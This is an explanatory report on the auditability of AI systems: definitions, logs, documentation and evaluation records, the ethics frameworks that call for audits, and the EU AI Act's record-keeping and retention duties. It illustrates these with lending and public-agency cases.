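# Auditability of AI Systems: Logs, Documentation and Evaluation Records as a Basis for Reliability, Harm Prevention and Accountability

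## What it means for an AI system to be auditable

An AI system is auditable when someone other than its builder can obtain enough trustworthy evidence to check claims about how the builder made it and what it did. An audit uses evidence to systematically check a system, or the organisation around it, against stated criteria. Regulators, companies, researchers and journalists audit AI systems ranging from credit models to agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing files. Policymakers write auditability into their frameworks in the hope that it will make systems more reliable, prevent harm and let people hold someone to account.

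A refused loan shows what is involved. In March a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 580. The bank's cut-off that month is 600, so it refuses the loan. In November the applicant complains to a regulator that the bank discriminated against her. The investigator who takes up the complaint needs six things from March:

- the version of the model, since the bank may have replaced it twice by November
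- the input, meaning the data the model actually received, which can differ from what the applicant typed
- the output, here the 580
- the rule that turned a 580 into a refusal
- the name of the person who approved the refusal or could have overridden it
- the test results that justified using the model at all

If nobody kept these in March, they can't be reliably recreated in November, because running the old application through the current model only produces the current model's answer.

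Real lenders do lose such evidence, or never create it. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, alleges that until 2018 underwriters could override the model's recommendation on both approval and price, and the company had no practice for recording why. It also alleges that employees who refused an applicant by hand chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the educational factors the models used, and that an employee who could not find the true reason picked another one. Earnest denies all the allegations. If they are true, an investigator would have found no recorded reason for some decisions and a false reason for others. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

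### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property of the system that makes accountability possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing events from the evidence and comparing them with the rules.

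In one example, an office agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information the company should have withheld. The company must find out what happened, whether the agent broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Ordinary monitoring may not be enough, because a dashboard can show that the agent sent an email even if the approvals and data behind each action were never recorded.

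Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly a tautology, because they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. The word is ordinarily used more loosely. Earnest paid and accepted new controls even though, according to the Attorney General, nobody had a practice of recording the overrides. The office alleged that this gap was itself one of the company's unfair practices. A regulator can hold a company accountable for missing evidence, but without that evidence it cannot establish whether a particular applicant lost her loan to an underwriter's bias.

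Even good audit evidence produces accountability only if courts, regulators or citizen groups understand it and act on it, as Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* instead treats auditability as one half of accountability. The other half is answerability, an unbroken chain of people who must justify the system's decisions. In the loan case, answerability means that the bank can name the person responsible for the refusal, and auditability means that it can show how she and her colleagues reached it.

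### Three published definitions

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete audit questions. An artefact is any piece of evidence, from a design document to a log entry. The researchers worked with two industrial projects, where the questions were quite simple. Operators of a system that extracts details from environmental permits wanted to know its average confidence for each type of detail over time. On a health data platform, a typical question was whether the patient consent check had run during data collection.

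Whether a system is auditable depends on the question an auditor needs to answer. A bank that stores every score but not the cut-off can show an investigator what the model produced in March, but not why 580 meant refusal. This is also a reason not to log everything. Waltersdorfer and colleagues consider total tracking seldom feasible and not sensible either, because a mass of traces can obscure the relevant ones and because logs raise privacy problems of their own. However, their definition does not require an outside auditor. Any stakeholder with authority to examine the system counts, so a bank whose records only its own staff may see could satisfy it.

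*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their lifecycle. This definition adds independence, so the investigator is now someone outside the bank who assesses the system against a standard such as fair-lending law. Her questions also cover how the bank chose its training data. The paper treats organisational processes as part of auditability too. It draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", in which auditor and audited negotiate what will count as evidence. On this view, a bank has to build auditability into its procedures, because buying a model with a logging feature is not enough.

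Nian and colleagues require the system to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Their definition adds the requirement that the record be trustworthy. Suppose a database administrator at the bank could have changed the 580 in October without leaving a trace. The stored score may well be accurate, but the investigator cannot know that. Their formal version sets a minimum for each of five measurable dimensions of auditability, one of which is the protection of the record against alteration. This makes it the most exact of the three definitions, but it is also the least tested. They give no empirical guidance on where to set the minimums, cover only rules that a machine can check, and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

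All three definitions assume that there are claims to check the evidence against. Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck make this explicit in *Audits for Trust*, where an auditable system needs verifiable claims, evidence that bears on them, and a means for the auditor to test the claims against the evidence. If the bank never stated what its model was supposed to predict, or for whom, even a perfect log gives the auditor little to confirm or refute.

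### How auditability differs from transparency and explainability

Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Both make an audit easier, but neither is the same as auditability, as examples from loan models show.

Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people. Such a model is about as explainable as automated lending gets, since anyone with the scorecard can add up the points. However, the Attorney General alleged that underwriters had no consistent practice for recording their discretionary changes to the model's recommendations. Knowing how the scorecard works does not help an investigator find out what an underwriter did with a particular application.

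Credit decisions on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, were opaque to customers, but a regulator with the power to demand records could check them. In November 2019 a customer complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, and that customer service could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how its staff read several thousand pages of records, ran a regression analysis on underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, and asked the bank to explain each decision that had led to a complaint to the department. The bank identified the factors every time, including credit score, income and missed payments. The department found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find a lack of transparency towards customers.

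Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions, but a decision can be auditable even when nobody can explain it. If a bank used a neural network whose scores nobody could trace to reasons, but kept all six items listed above, the investigator could still rerun the March version on the stored input, confirm the score of 580, and compare refusal rates between groups of applicants. She could not tell the applicant the reasons for the score, which would leave the bank with a legal problem in the United States, where lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal.

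People who apply an explainable rule can also fail to see its effects. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO selected students for checks on their grants using a simple rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Verma and colleagues recount that external audits, for which DUO supplied data and documentation, were needed to show that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

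Publishing a system's code does not guarantee that the system can be audited. Fernsel and colleagues assessed the dropout-prediction feature of Moodle, an open-source learning platform, and found that incomplete documentation, weak monitoring and a lack of test data limited its auditability.

### Kinds of evidence

The investigator's six items come from three kinds of record. An event log is a time-ordered record that software writes automatically while a system runs. It should hold the model version, the input, the output and the approval. Documentation is a written account of the system's purpose, data, design, tests and limits. The investigator would look there for the cut-off rule and the reasons for it. An evaluation trail consists of the stored versions, settings, tasks, transcripts, grading and scores that let someone check or repeat a test. A statement in a report that the bank "tested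 the model for fairness" is documentation, but checking it requires the test data and the results for each group, which belong to the evaluation trail.

Earnest's settlement requires all three. The company must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with each model's data, parameters, dates of active use and fair-lending test results. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, and the outcome. It must keep documentation of each algorithmic decision for four years. Regulation B, a federal lending rule published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), already required lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons. The settlement adds a history of the model to these records about the applicant.

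Documentation is the easiest of the three to read, but it can also most easily stop matching practice. Earnest had a policy requiring that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received one, which an auditor could not have learned from the policy alone.

### Access and independence

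How much an auditor can learn also depends on access. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets her inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Diakopoulos describes a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers context such as the training data.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it does not expose trade secrets, the same test works on very different models, and auditors can definitively attribute the resulting evidence to the system. For example, an auditor can submit two loan applications that differ in one field and compare the answers. Black-box access also suits what they call prospective audits, which examine a system before release or on cases that have not yet arisen. The refused loan needs a retrospective audit,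 which examines past behaviour, and queries alone are a poor substitute for records there. They cannot show which version made the decision in March or whether an underwriter intervened. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests do not show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

It also matters who conducts the audit. In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself. Internal auditors usually see more than outsiders do, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent and rarely learn the results. Diakopoulos would prefer to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance". A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both the system's developer and its buyer. Cen and Alur use a narrower definition. They call an auditor hired by the audited organisation, such as a consultancy paid by the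 bank, "external". Their third parties are regulators, journalists and non-profits that the organisation does not pay, so the Attorney General would qualify.

### Origins

Auditing comes from finance. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and the modern profession to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. He also repeats a warning from Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Social scientists use "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In one, researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Black-box tests of AI systems for discrimination use the same method.

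Computer security contributed automatic record-keeping to the idea of auditability. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, required many trusted systems to keep a protected audit trail so that investigators could trace security-relevant actions to the responsible user.

The two traditions met on 12 January 2017, when the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published seven principles for algorithms. *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) lists auditability sixth: institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them in cases of suspected harm. Accountability, explanation, data provenance (the recorded origin of the training data) and testing are separate principles. The accountability principle holds institutions responsible for their algorithms'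 decisions even where nobody can feasibly explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. The council presented the list as a way to limit harmful bias, but its chair, Stuart Shapiro, said in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following it could not guarantee unbiased results. ACM's European policy committee endorsed the statement that May, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017).

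## Why ethics frameworks ask for auditability

ACM's policy council listed auditability among its seven principles in 2017, when few such lists existed. By early 2019 governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups had published dozens, and many of them recommend audits. Some list audits under accountability, others under transparency or the prevention of harm, and few give a reason. The choice affects what counts as failure. An audit that only helps victims win compensation has come too late if a regulator required it to prevent harm, but has served its purpose if the regulator required it for accountability.

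### What surveys of the guidelines found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, all released by 23 April 2019, and grouped their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. Non-maleficence (not causing harm) and responsibility and accountability each appeared in 60.

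Audits are a recommended measure under three of the eleven principles, but auditability is not a principle itself. Under transparency, data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups to propose audits, while companies mostly preferred technical solutions. Under justice, audits are listed with testing and monitoring as ways to pursue fairness. Under non-maleficence, the documents recommend audits and assessments by internal units, customers, users, independent third parties or governments, often against a standard. The summary of responsibility and accountability covers acting with integrity, settling legal liability, whistleblowing and teaching ethics to engineers, but does not mention audits.

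The passages that recommend audits cite 19 different documents, ten under transparency, four under justice and eight under non-maleficence, with some cited under more than one principle. The sample includes two more documents that address auditability. The ACM statement makes it a principle of its own, and the guidelines of the European Union's expert group place it under accountability. So 19 is a minimum, and the researchers' summary probably doesn't link audits to accountability because of how they condensed their material. The citations also make the contrast between companies and other organizations less clear, since Microsoft, Intel and a software industry association are among the eight sources under non-maleficence.

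Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared a smaller set of 21 guidelines, chosen for their relevance to the international debate. He marked an issue as present only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short documents. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 guidelines, and "human oversight, control, auditing" appeared in 12. A guideline could count toward this last category by calling either for a person to be able to switch a system off or for an outside body to inspect it, so his table does not show how many of the 12 discuss audits.

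A third survey, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), coded 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical topics to look for disagreement. It found meaningful differences between the three sectors, where earlier studies had found some degree of consensus. This fits the split that Jobin and colleagues saw between bodies that want audits and companies that want technical solutions. All three surveys cover documents only up to 2019, before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use.

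Counting documents shows what organisations were willing to ask for in public, but not whether the requirement works, because guidelines only state intentions and the surveys did not follow any system to see whether an audit improved it. Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines influence the decisions of people who build AI, and answers "No, most often not", mainly because the guidelines lack enforcement. A company that ignores them risks some damage to its reputation or losing its membership of a professional body, and he considers both threats weak. He also suspects that industry guidelines serve to persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. He argues this mostly from theory, and notes that researchers had written almost nothing about how organisations put ethical goals into practice.

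### Where single frameworks put it

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, set out seven requirements in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Auditability is part of the seventh, accountability, where it "plays a key role" because it enables people to assess algorithms, data and design processes, "especially in critical applications". The same requirement calls for accessible redress, a way for people to have a wrong put right.

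The group placed concepts closely related to auditability under other requirements. Traceability comes under transparency, while reliability and reproducibility come under technical robustness and safety. The group says that only a system with these last two qualities can minimise and prevent unintentional harm. In the case of the refused loan, the stored score of 580 would fall under three requirements. Keeping the score is traceability, getting 580 again from the same model and input is reproducibility, and letting the investigator use the score to judge the bank is auditability.

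The Commission's summary of the guidelines links reliability to harm prevention and auditability to accountability, but it contains no claim that auditability makes a system more reliable or less harmful. Readers have to infer that, perhaps from the fact that nobody can reproduce a result without a record of how it was produced. The group did see some connection, since its pilot checklist lists traceability and logging as ways to make a system auditable.

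The High-Level Expert Group on AI's final checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), keeps the same layout. It groups auditability with risk management under accountability, and traceability with explainability and communication under transparency. Developers and deployers fill in the list themselves, so a company can declare its system auditable before anyone outside the company has tried to audit it.

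*A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) sorts the principles found in other frameworks into six categories. The paper comes from the UN's technology office and does not necessarily represent the organisation's official views. Auditability falls under accountability, together with transparency, lawfulness and an "ethical black box", a recorder like those in aircraft. Security and safety fall under non-maleficence. Technical robustness falls under competence, which is close to what engineers mean by reliability.

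Hogenhout also includes the needs of auditors among the arguments for explainable AI, since they require tools to check whether a model complies with regulations. In this argument explainability is a means to auditability, while the EU group treats auditability as a means to accountability. The two views are compatible, but they show that a technical feature can be several steps removed from the value that is supposed to justify it.

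Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles* includes auditing under several of its 37 principles but does not list it as a separate one, although an accompanying note refers to "Audit" as if it were. Accountability includes a periodic audit to identify vulnerabilities. Transparency "facilitates audit by third parties", and the entry on truth, which concerns unfair or deceptive outcomes, also mentions making audits easier. Trustworthiness draws on auditing and certification. A later note maps auditing to accountability, governance "and other principles", and describes it as tracking performance and compliance, keeping records of decisions and updates, and correcting what has gone wrong.

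Guidance from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents auditing as a part of running an organisation properly that needs no ethical justification. It advises organisations to adopt AI risk policies that set, among many other things, how often and in what detail they will monitor, audit and review their systems.

| Framework | Where auditing or auditability appears | Reason given |
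|---|---|---|
| ACM's US policy council (2017) | A principle of its own | Auditors can examine models, data and decisions when someone suspects harm |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) | Accountability | People can assess algorithms, data and design processes |
| Hogenhout (2021) | Accountability | Auditors need to check compliance with regulations |
| Stanford Law School | Accountability, transparency, truth, trustworthiness | Audits identify vulnerabilities, and frequent audits tend to reduce errors |
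| NIST | Organisational policies on risk | None in the list of policies |

Accountability is the most common heading in the table, but later frameworks agree with earlier ones partly because their writers copied from them. Hogenhout built his list from the work of the EU group, ACM, the OECD and others, and Stanford's author took many of the 37 principles from the OECD, UNESCO, NIST and similar bodies.

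They also asked for something auditors could not yet fully deliver. Three years after the EU guidelines, Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022) described many methods and tools for auditing AI as still being researched and not yet usable in practice.

### Reliability

The frameworks mostly assert their reasons in a phrase. Written out in full, the case that auditability makes systems more reliable runs like this:

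1. Records of tests and use expose faults, and let other people repeat a result.
2. Developers who learn of a fault can correct it.
3. Therefore, auditable systems become more reliable.

If a bank keeps its test results and each version of its model, an engineer who notices a jump in refusals after an update can run last month's applications through the old and new versions and find the cases where the decisions differ. Without the old version, she can only guess whether the model or the applicants changed.

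However, this argument applies only to faults that show up in the records, and some do not. Suppose the applicant with a score of 580 would have repaid her loan in full. Because the bank refused her, even a perfect log of her application contains no sign of a mistake. The bank can find the applicants it wrongly approved from its records of approved loans, but to find those it wrongly refused, it would have to lend to some people below the cut-off or get repayment data from other lenders.

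Repeatable results can still be wrong, as when a model gives the same applicant an incorrect score of 580 every time. A log of past use covers only the conditions that have occurred, so it provides little evidence of robustness, which is reliability under disturbed or unusual conditions. To assess robustness, the bank would have to test the model on, for example, applications from a recession, and keep an evaluation trail of the tests.

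Finally, somebody has to read the records and be able to change the system. Logs are easy to collect but tedious to read, so they may go unread. A bank that finds a problem in its logs may also be unable to correct it if it bought the model from a vendor that has no duty to fix it.

A Stanford Law School note states the argument's conclusion most directly, claiming that frequent audits tend to reduce errors and failures, but it offers no data. Organisations that audit more often may have fewer failures because they are more careful in general. The entry on reliability in the same list relies on continuous validation, routine tests of a system's guardrails and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but does not mention audits. Another note adds that red teaming can help a developer show a regulator that it used reasonable procedures to find flaws. Testing may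 improve the system even if nobody records it, but without a record the developer has little to show the regulator.

### Harm prevention

Two mechanisms could connect auditability with fewer injuries. One works by finding faults and the other by changing behaviour.

1. Checks before release and during use catch some dangerous faults before they hurt people, or before they hurt more people.
2. Companies that expect a check take more care.
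3. Therefore, auditability prevents harm.

Catching faults before they cause harm requires early assessment. Hogenhout suggests assessing a system at the start of a project, before deployment, and periodically while it runs. The external audits of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, came after it had already selected students for checks, so they could only help to stop the practice and establish who deserved compensation.

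Preventing harm through audits also requires the right criteria, because an audit will usually miss a harm that no requirement covers. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines mostly describe harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, and an auditor can test for each of these. Some documents also mention loss of skills or damage to long-term social well-being, which are much harder to check in one system at one bank. Once the auditor has found a problem, somebody must have the authority to delay the release or switch the system off.

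The claim about deterrence depends on the size of the threat. In the standard economic model, a company that cares only about money takes a precaution if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds the cost. The expected penalty is a product of four terms:

*chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the fault × chance that someone then imposes a penalty × size of the penalty*

Suppose a bank can save $200,000 by skipping a fairness test. There is a 10% chance of an audit, poor records give the auditor a 50% chance of finding the problem, and a regulator penalizes half of such findings. If the penalty is $2.5 million, the amount Earnest paid, the expected cost of skipping the test is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2.5 million, or $62,500, so the bank skips it. Perfect records would raise the auditor's chance to 100% and the expected cost to $125,000, which is still less than the savings. If the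 regulator also doubled the chance of an audit to 20%, the expected cost would be $250,000 and the bank would run the test. Apart from the penalty, these numbers are invented, and the people who run real companies also care about publicity and their own consciences. But because the probabilities are multiplied, auditability deters little if the chance of an audit or of a penalty is close to zero.

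Deterrence also works only on choices. The EU group is concerned with unintentional harm, and the threat of a penalty can't prevent a fault the company doesn't know about. But a high enough penalty for failing to look for faults can lead the company to look for them.

Audits may even increase harm by giving false comfort. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) surveyed the auditing field and catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations who audit algorithms or do directly relevant work. It warns that without a clear understanding of audit practice or widely used standards, outsiders can hardly verify claims that a product has passed an audit, and these claims may make bias and harm worse. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool because of its audit certificate and then watch it less closely. Jobin and colleagues found that a minority of guidelines include a related warning that public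 trust in AI may weaken scrutiny of the companies that make it.

These authors propose better auditing as the remedy. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that calls for audits to expose and mitigate harm are multiplying, and that consultancies such as KPMG and Deloitte already market them. It argues that the industry must first agree on what audits are for and how to conduct them. Verma and colleagues look to financial auditing, which is widely credited with promoting trust. They attribute this to professional standards, independent auditors and confidence in the institution of auditing, which they say auditors and others built together over time. AI auditors can adopt accounting terms immediately, but establishing those conditions will take longer.

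Records can therefore help prevent harm only if audits are timely and competent, their criteria cover the harm in question, and someone can stop the system or punish the company. The guidelines do not address whether audits of deployed systems have led companies to change those systems.

### Accountability

Here the connection with records is tightest:

1. To hold someone to account for a decision, people need to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible.
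2. Records of the system and of the people around it supply that evidence.
3. Therefore, records make it possible to assign fault and give redress.

The claim that records can show who was responsible is the weak point in the case for auditability. Hogenhout asks who should answer for an accident caused by an autonomous car, and suggests the owner, the dealer, the manufacturer of the AI, or the supplier of its training data. A log might show that the car failed to recognise a cyclist, and a data sheet might show that the training images contained few cyclists. Neither record would settle which of the four is responsible, because that depends on who had a duty to prevent the failure, which lawmakers, courts or contracts have to establish.

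Ethics guidelines give little help in deciding who is responsible. Jobin and colleagues found that they rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they name very different parties as responsible, including developers, designers, institutions and industry as a whole. Some also disagree about whether AI itself could be accountable in the way a person is. Several documents recommend settling liability in advance or by contract, but in practice contracts often favour the developer. Several notes in the Stanford document criticise the terms of popular AI products for disclaiming practically all liability and leaving the user to bear the risk. If such a disclaimer holds up in court, a customer could have conclusive evidence that a chatbot caused her loss and still recover nothing from its developer.

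Someone must also have the power to act, and the injured person must know they have grounds to complain. The applicant with the 580 went to a regulator because she suspected discrimination. Other applicants may have assumed that the bank had good reasons. The regulator could demand the records and penalise the bank, which a journalist or university researcher with the same evidence could not do. Hagendorff worries that industry-led guidelines give the impression that companies can take over this role from the state. A company that writes its own principles, audits itself against them and decides how to act on the findings may keep excellent records and still be accountable only to itself.

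The EU group seems to have partly recognised that auditability needs to be paired with redress, since it puts both under the same requirement. Someone wrongly refused a loan can use records to learn what happened, which has some value, but she needs redress to get the loan.

US policymakers have used "accountability" even more broadly. *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), asks about measures that give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe, among other things. Effectiveness is close to reliability and safety is close to harm prevention, so the agency's term covers those aims too. This helps explain why authors often treat auditability as part of accountability, even when they hope it will also improve the system.

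### Is auditability only a means?

All three arguments value auditability for what it makes possible, not as good in itself. Jobin and colleagues repeat the view that transparency is not an ethical principle but "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles", a description that fits auditability equally well. Records kept for auditing can also do harm. A detailed log of loan applications can help an investigator find discrimination, but it can also help a thief who steals it.

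Auditability seems to matter ethically because of what it helps achieve. A bank that keeps immaculate records of a discriminatory model but never looks at them has not helped its applicants. Few people would want an audit trail for a program that suggests chess openings, and the EU group emphasises critical applications. If auditability mattered ethically in itself, we would expect it to matter even when little is at stake.

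The usual argument for auditability is that some aims cannot be met without it, but the strength of this argument depends on the aim. A system can be reliable and harmless even if nobody has kept any records. Without evidence, though, people have no good reason to believe that it is, which is a serious problem when they must decide whether to use it in a hospital. Accountability itself depends on evidence. Nian and colleagues include evidence in their definition of it, and even in the looser everyday sense, a court cannot give a wrongly refused applicant a remedy if nobody can show that the refusal was wrong.

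Even so, something can be necessary for a purpose without being valuable in itself. A ladder may be the only way onto a roof, but it is useless to someone who has no reason to go up.

A harder case for the instrumental view is one in which two banks each correctly score an applicant at 580 and refuse her. One bank stores the record, and the other deletes everything the same evening. She never complains to either, and nothing else goes wrong. Many people will feel that the second bank has still treated her badly. If it has, records seem to matter even when they would have made no difference to reliability, harm or blame.

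I think the best explanation is that the second bank took away her chance to challenge the decision. Some of the guidelines in Jobin and colleagues' sample ask for such a chance under the heading of justice. Suppose a third bank stores the records forever in an archive nobody may open. It has treated her just as badly as the second, so the records themselves are not what she was entitled to. Auditability is therefore still a means, but one of its purposes is to support a right of appeal that she has whether or not she uses it.

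What someone must prove to justify auditability depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a bank to keep logs because they make its model more reliable or prevent discrimination needs evidence that they do, particularly where the logs contain personal data that privacy law might otherwise require the bank to delete. Someone who wants the logs so that applicants can appeal needs to show only that the records are accurate, that applicants or their representatives can access them, and that a successful appeal changes the decision.

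## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires companies to keep records for systems it classifies as high-risk, whereas ethics guidelines can only recommend this. Companies have until at least December 2027 to comply. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a bank buys its credit model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

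A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, through which the Act can also cover AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device or a toy. A provider that concludes its Annex III system poses no significant risk is exempt from most of the duties, but it must record its reasons before it sells the system and show them to any authority that asks.

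### The EU's two main records

The table follows the Council of the European Union's text of the Act as adopted in 2024, with the amendments of 2026.

| Record | Who writes and keeps it | What it holds | Minimum retention | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Provider | Purpose, versions, design, data, tests, risks and later changes | 10 years from the system's sale or first use | National authorities, and the independent body that certifies the system, if there is one |
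| Event logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system writes them; provider and deployer each keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risks, major modifications and monitoring | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Event logs of remote biometric identification (Article 12(3)) | As for other event logs | Also the times of use, the database searched, the inputs that matched and the people who checked the result | As for other event logs | As for other event logs |

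*Article 11*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The nine items in the Commission's *Annex IV* include much of what the investigator of the refused loan would want. The provider must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, explain the main design choices, and describe where the training data came from. It must also include its test logs and the test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and state how accurate the system is for specific groups.

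These test records come close to an evaluation trail. But Annex IV requires providers to document only the main characteristics of the test data, so a regulator who wants to repeat a test has to use a separate power to obtain the data sets. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a provider can't run ten fairness measures and then choose the one on which its model does best.

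The Commission's *Article 12*, on event logs, is much less specific. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in operation. To serve these purposes in practice, the appliedAI Institute suggests logging each output with information about how the system produced it, and giving every data set a unique identifier and each training run an identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they made the model.

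Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list the fields that a credit or hiring system must log, so the provider largely decides whether to record the model version, the cut-off or the name of the person who approved a refusal. The article also does not require a tamper-evident log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records settle a given claim, so a log can comply with it and still not settle the claim.

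Only remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, has a minimum list. The log must contain:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. An investigator could use this log to find the photograph that led to a wrongful arrest and the officers who confirmed the match. But because the required records cover only inputs that matched, the investigator could not use them to calculate how often the system missed someone on the watchlist.

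### Retention and access

Six months is short compared with the time people take to complain. The applicant who was refused a loan waited eight months, and by then a bank that kept its logs for only six could have deleted hers. The Act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for a loan could well mean longer than six months. Banks must also keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The Act has no similar additional rule for employers or landlords.

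The ten-year period for technical documentation is longer, but it starts when the system is sold or first used, not when it makes a disputed decision. If a system harms someone nine years after that date, its provider has to keep the documentation for only one more year.

Regulators have much better access than anyone else. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can see source code only if it is necessary to assess compliance and other ways of checking have failed or proved insufficient. For a bank's systems, the market surveillance authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain records through the market surveillance authority. If the records do not show whether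 someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the authority to arrange a technical test of the system.

The articles on logs and documentation do not give journalists, researchers or the people assessed with the system access to these records. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. The Act also gives many of them a right to an explanation of the system's role, and data protection law lets them request their own data. They can therefore learn something about their own case, but they need a regulator or a court to compare it with other people's.

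### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponing them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. No company has yet had to keep these records, so there is no evidence on whether they make systems safer or fairer.

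Many systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later ones, so a vendor that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without the required logs or documentation. This gives vendors a reason to rush products to market and then avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would improve them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

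The amendments also let more companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, including some that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Certifying bodies must accept this form. They also allow the Commission to limit specific duties for Annex I products, including logging and documentation, where a product-safety law already gives equal or better protection.

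### What the standards add

Standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies therefore have good reason to use such a standard as their main guide to what the law requires.

The logging standard for Article 12, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. It is the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. Any further delay would leave vendors little time to build what it requires.

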